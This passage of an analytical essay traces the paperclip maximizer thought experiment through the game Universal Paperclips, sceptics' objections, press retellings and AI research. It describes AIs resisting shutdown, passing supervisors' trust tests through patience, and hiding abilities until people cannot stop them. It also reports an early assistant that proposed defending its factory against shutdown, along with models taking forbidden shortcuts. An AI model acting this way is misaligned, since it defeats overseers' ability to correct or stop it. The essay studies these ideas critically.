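The game also makes extinction fun. Business Insider's writer reminds players that they are simulating "the total extinction and eradication of humanity", then adds, "Enjoy!" Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse* says the premise alone would have made "a fun gag", possibly at the expense of AI researchers. Another Vice writer imagines what the game leaves out, including doomed last stands and rebel probes trying to warn the next planet. Dying civilizations pass on the image of the paperclip until the whole galaxy knows it as a symbol worse than the swastika. The player sees only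 numbers going up, which makes the AI's indifference vivid but also lets the player share it.

A player can enjoy the game and still find it unsettling. The same writer felt slightly scared while cackling at the game's audacity, and Warren found that in 2026 "the joke lands harder". But both write about games for a living and may think harder about them than most players do.

### Would a clever machine be so stupid?

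An obvious objection to the paperclip story is that a machine clever enough to conquer the Earth would be clever enough to see that nobody wanted this. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a well-known version of this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that the story requires people who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works", and an AI that can "transmute elements and rewire brains" but wrecks the world through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker considers working out what a speaker means and balancing one aim against another to be part of intelligence.

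Bostrom had already answered the point about misunderstanding in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose that programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it decides to do so by putting electrodes in their brains. The AI may understand that the programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is the one they built into it, and what they meant matters to it only if that helps it achieve the goal. A poker player likewise understands that her opponent wants to win, but she doesn't fold out of sympathy, and she may use that knowledge to beat him.

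The AI in Universal Paperclips has to understand people well to write a jingle that sells, settle their wars and work out their extrapolated wishes, so it doesn't make the kind of blunder Pinker describes. A player who thinks about this can answer Pinker's objection. But Business Insider's writer, summarizing Bostrom for the game's players, says that a superintelligence "might not realize" how much harm it was doing. An AI like that would be making an elementary blunder, so Pinker's objection is much stronger against this summary than against the game.

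His point about testing is stronger. People can test an AI before giving it much power, and tests can catch a machine that is confused or impatient. The supervisors in the game do something similar by extending Trust step by step, but a patient AI passes. So the disagreement is partly about whether people can design tests that a patient AI would fail.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticizes thought experiments like Bostrom's for assuming that a machine could be superintelligent "without any basic humanlike common sense" and still have all the speed and precision of a computer. In a 2019 New York Times essay, she had called the imagined AI "strangely mechanical". She suspects that human intelligence is so bound up with our bodies, emotions and culture that nobody could separate it out and attach it to a goal like making paperclips.

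The distinction between understanding and caring is a weaker reply to Mitchell than to Pinker, because she doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly. Her objection is close to Heylighen's argument that a mind without values couldn't tell what is relevant. It depends on whether a machine that learns what people value also comes to pursue it. Language models have plenty of common sense about paperclips and mostly behave accordingly. But some of those that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested took shortcuts that the rules forbade. So understanding a rule doesn't guarantee following it, although in those tests the violations were only occasional and the stakes were small.

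### Sceptics who didn't need the game

Some people thought the example was misleading for reasons unrelated to Lantz's game. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls the months he spent among AI's early doomsayers a little over a decade ago, before the game existed. He describes the paperclip maximizer as deliberately absurd. He didn't believe in the danger, but the example interested him because it showed how rationalism, taken to extremes, could become "a kind of madness".

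In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares warnings about AI to religious prophecies of the end of the world. Both begin with a flawed world and a prophecy, then pass through trials to a final danger, from which a saviour leads the worthy into paradise. In the AI version, the saviour is the researcher who solves alignment. Thelot concludes that such warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) similarly claims in its subtitle that the paperclip maximizer tells us less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears.

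These critics may be right about why the story appeals to people, but a story can appeal for suspect reasons and still illustrate a sound argument. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the apocalypse. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date, but Bostrom's example doesn't predict anything. The Engelsberg essay opens with thought experiments that turned out well, including the sixteen-year-old Einstein imagining himself running beside a beam of light. This was valuable because it eventually led to a theory that physicists could test, even though it didn't prove anything about light. By that standard, the paperclip maximizer is worth about as much as the experiments it leads to, and researchers have only recently begun to run them.

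A narrower complaint is that the example points people toward the wrong kind of failure, which is probably why LessWrong renamed it. For example, in Thelot's retelling, an AI that makes paperclips "without explicit safeguards" may consume the Earth, so the natural remedy would seem to be adding safeguards to the instructions. Thelot also uses "instrumental convergence" for the whole scenario, including the AI's escape and sudden betrayal, though the term properly refers only to one modest claim within it, about the means that agents would seek. A reader who learns the term from this essay would struggle to see how Thorstad can accept that power is useful for many goals and still reject the catastrophe.

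### What journalists keep and what they drop

The two 2017 articles that introduce Bostrom through the game both quote his paper's passage about the programmers' mistake. In explaining it, Business Insider's writer describes the AI as ignorant rather than indifferent. Vice's reviewer correctly describes the indifference, observing that our bodies and paperclips are both made of matter, but calls this "dangerous orthogonality". This confuses orthogonality with instrumental convergence, which is the idea that explains why our matter would be useful to the AI.

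The 2026 articles are part of a burst of coverage that O'Connell attributes to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic that September, warning that AI could kill everyone. IFLScience published its article on 12 September, and TSN's Ukrainian retelling, *Кінець світу може настати через офісні скріпки*, credits that article as its source. Gazzetta.gr's Greek retelling, *Πώς μια υπερφυής τεχνητή νοημοσύνη, σχεδιασμένη να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες, θα μπορούσε να*, has much of the same material.

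These two explain more than the 2017 articles in one respect, because both quote Bostrom on why the AI would want people gone. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. TSN's writer also mentions a subtler failure that people who cite the paperclip example usually leave out, a false utopia in which humanity has lost something it needs.

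But the same writer says the AI destroys humanity by accident, then, a few paragraphs later, quotes Bostrom on why it would do so deliberately. The article ends by warning that people could become slaves of the machine, although in Bostrom's scenario their atoms would be more useful to it than their labor.

Gazzetta.gr misquotes Bostrom. It follows his definition of superintelligence with a warning, inside the same quotation marks, that imprecise goals can lead to a loss of control. In his paper, Bostrom follows the definition with a sentence about hardware, explaining that a superintelligence could run on anything from a digital computer to cultured brain tissue. The added warning also gets the danger wrong, because "make as many paperclips as possible" is about as precise as a goal can be and is dangerous because of everything it leaves out.

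| Retelling | Why people die | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Business Insider, 2017 | The AI may not realize that it is doing harm | An AI could understand the harm and not care |
| Vice, 2017 | Bodies are matter, and so are paperclips | Why a very intelligent machine could have this goal |
| TSN, 2026 | By accident, but also because people might switch the AI off | A consistent account of what the AI intends |
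| Gazzetta.gr, 2026 | People might switch the AI off, and their atoms are useful | A precise goal can still be disastrous |

None of these writers explains why the AI would resist a change of goal, which was the subject of Bostrom's first sentence about paperclips. But they all get across that the machine isn't malicious, or at least that its task is harmless. This is the part of the thought experiment that has survived best and that the game conveys most clearly.

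By 2026 some readers needed to stop thinking of AI as a program that answers questions, whereas Business Insider's readers had needed to forget the Terminator. Before presenting the scenario, *Μια υπερ-έξυπνη AI που θέλει απλώς να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες θα μπορούσε να* (Amprazis, 2026) explains that AI isn't only chatbots and can also run production lines.

Retellings also leave out Bostrom's conclusion. *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), an article in Brazil's *Exame*, traces the paperclips to his 2014 book and describes him as the godfather of the pessimists, now moving in the opposite direction. The article discusses his new study on when to build superintelligence. He calculates that if a friendly superintelligence could extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years, building it would raise people's expected lifespan as long as the risk of extinction stayed below 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years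 is worth 42 years, roughly what the average person has left. The change of direction is smaller than it looks, since in 2003 he already favoured building superintelligence soon.

### A joke paper and a science fiction benchmark

Researchers also misstate the thought experiment, sometimes on purpose. In *Back to Square One*, Ashley, Kanervisto and Bennett (2021) announce an AI with superhuman ability at Chutes and Ladders, a children's game of pure chance. Citing "a half-remembered advertisement" for Bostrom's 2014 book, they claim that every machine with superhuman abilities will eventually produce a limitless supply of paperclips "via some arcane process". They say nobody understands the process well but people like to ramble about it at parties, and a footnote cites personal communication from every researcher in the field. They conclude that building such a machine is of the greatest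 importance because working from home threatens the supply of stationery.

This version leaves out the goal. Bostrom's machine makes paperclips because it was built to, whereas here paperclips are just what clever machines produce. Ashley and colleagues clearly know better. Another footnote limits the supply to the matter within the machine's light cone, the region it could ever reach. They also propose to solve climate change permanently by making the planet uninhabitable, which is an example of a goal achieved in the wrong way. The joke depends on readers having met people who tell the story like this, so it is good evidence that by 2021 the paperclips had become a party cliché among AI researchers. But the paper makes fun of an advertisement for a book, so it doesn't show that the game was responsible.

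Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, treat the maximizer more seriously but group it with fictional characters. They asked a language model to recall moments in 824 works when an AI or a robot made an important decision, and to turn each into a question with good and bad answers. One figure uses WALL-E, Skynet from The Terminator, HAL 9000 from 2001 and the paperclip maximizer as examples. The 824 works include 95 scientific books, so Sermanet and colleagues didn't simply mistake Bostrom's work for fiction, but they call the whole collection science fiction literature.

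Turning the thought experiment into a question changes it. The AI in the question explains that it could convert all atoms, including people, into paperclips, and asks what it should do. People who judged the answers approved of those that told it to ask its creators for clarification and to question its own programming. But a paperclip maximizer has no reason to ask, because its goal already determines what to do. The question makes sense only for an AI that is open to other values, and Bostrom designed his example to exclude such an AI.

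The benchmark's results have a similar limit. People approved of 21.2% of the choices made by the machines in the stories, 79.4% of those made by a current language model, and 95.8% when the model had written rules to follow. These results show that models can tell which answers people like, as Pinker would expect, but a paperclip maximizer could also do this.

### What a language model learned about paperclips

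The thought experiment has also influenced AI systems. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) describes how an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant responded when it was asked how to produce a large number of paperclips and told to think like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant proposed acquiring resources, building a huge automated factory, defending it against attempts to shut down production, and continuing until the resources ran out.

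Did it work this out, or had it read it somewhere? The direct way to find out would be to train the model again with a passage added or removed and see whether the answer changes, which is far too expensive to do for every passage. An influence function estimates the result instead. For a training passage and an answer, it is

influence ≈ −∇*f* · (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ ∇*L*

Here *f* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives this answer, and *L* is its error in predicting the passage. ∇ is how fast each changes as the model's parameters change, *G* measures how strongly the rest of the training holds the parameters in place, and λ is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable.

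Suppose a model had only two parameters. Training on a passage pushes the first up by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, but the first resists change twice as much as normal and the second half as much, so they rise by 0.1 and 0.2. If the logarithm of the answer's probability rises by 3 for each unit of the first parameter and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, the passage's influence is 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.1, which means it made the answer slightly more likely. Grosse and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation to make the calculation feasible.

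The results depended heavily on the model's size. For a model with 810 million parameters, the influential passage that Grosse and colleagues show is just the word "paper" repeated. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and many discussed the paperclip maximizer. The example they show for this model, which ranked fourth, is about machines that become self-aware and hide their abilities until people can no longer stop them. It mentions neither paperclips nor Lantz's game. Grosse and colleagues trace the scenario to Bostrom's 2014 book.

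The researchers found no nearly identical sentences in the training text, so the model wasn't reciting. They think it was imitating at a more abstract level, after training on descriptions of how such an AI is supposed to behave. Passages about complicated plans weren't among the most influential, which is weak evidence against the idea that the model planned its way to the answer. But they concede that an ability to plan might come from many passages, none of which would rank highly alone.

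The method has other limits. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training text, and they calculated influence for the model before it was trained to be an assistant. The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

Even so, the model's answer is a kind of retelling, and a better one than some in the press. It includes the defence against shutdown, which neither of the two 2017 articles mentions. Whatever the jokes did to the thought experiment, the model's training data preserved enough of the theory for it to reproduce the main steps. This isn't entirely reassuring, because in Branwen's story an AI learns to behave like a paperclip maximizer by reading about one, and the study suggests that a model can at least learn to talk like one that way.

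### Can anyone tell what the game changed?

Public opinion on AI risk responds to what people read. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present-day harms, which worried them much more throughout.

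So headlines like "reveals why AI could be a huge danger to humanity", from a Business Insider article on the game, may have made some readers more worried. But the experiments didn't test the paperclip example or any game. They also measured concern rather than understanding, and a person can be very worried about paperclips without knowing why a machine would resist being switched off.

It is impossible to tell how much the game contributed to any change in people's views since 2017. People who chose to play it were probably already more interested in AI than those who didn't, and Bostrom's book had been out for three years when the game was released. Since then, chatbots have reached a far larger audience than the game did, and by September 2026 a researcher's resignation could prompt widespread newspaper coverage of extinction.

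A detail that a writer could only have got from the game would be evidence of its influence. The best candidate is the company that the AI works for. Bostrom's 2003 paper has no company, but O'Connell's AI works for "a stationery company", much as the player's AI does at first. However, O'Connell was listening to these stories before the game came out, and the AI in Bostrom's 2014 book manages production in a factory, which a writer could easily turn into a company. The retellings by TSN and Gazzetta.gr don't mention the game or include its HypnoDrones, Trust or Drifters. This is only weak evidence that the game had little influence on them, because a journalist who first learned of the idea by playing the game would still look up Bostrom before writing about it.
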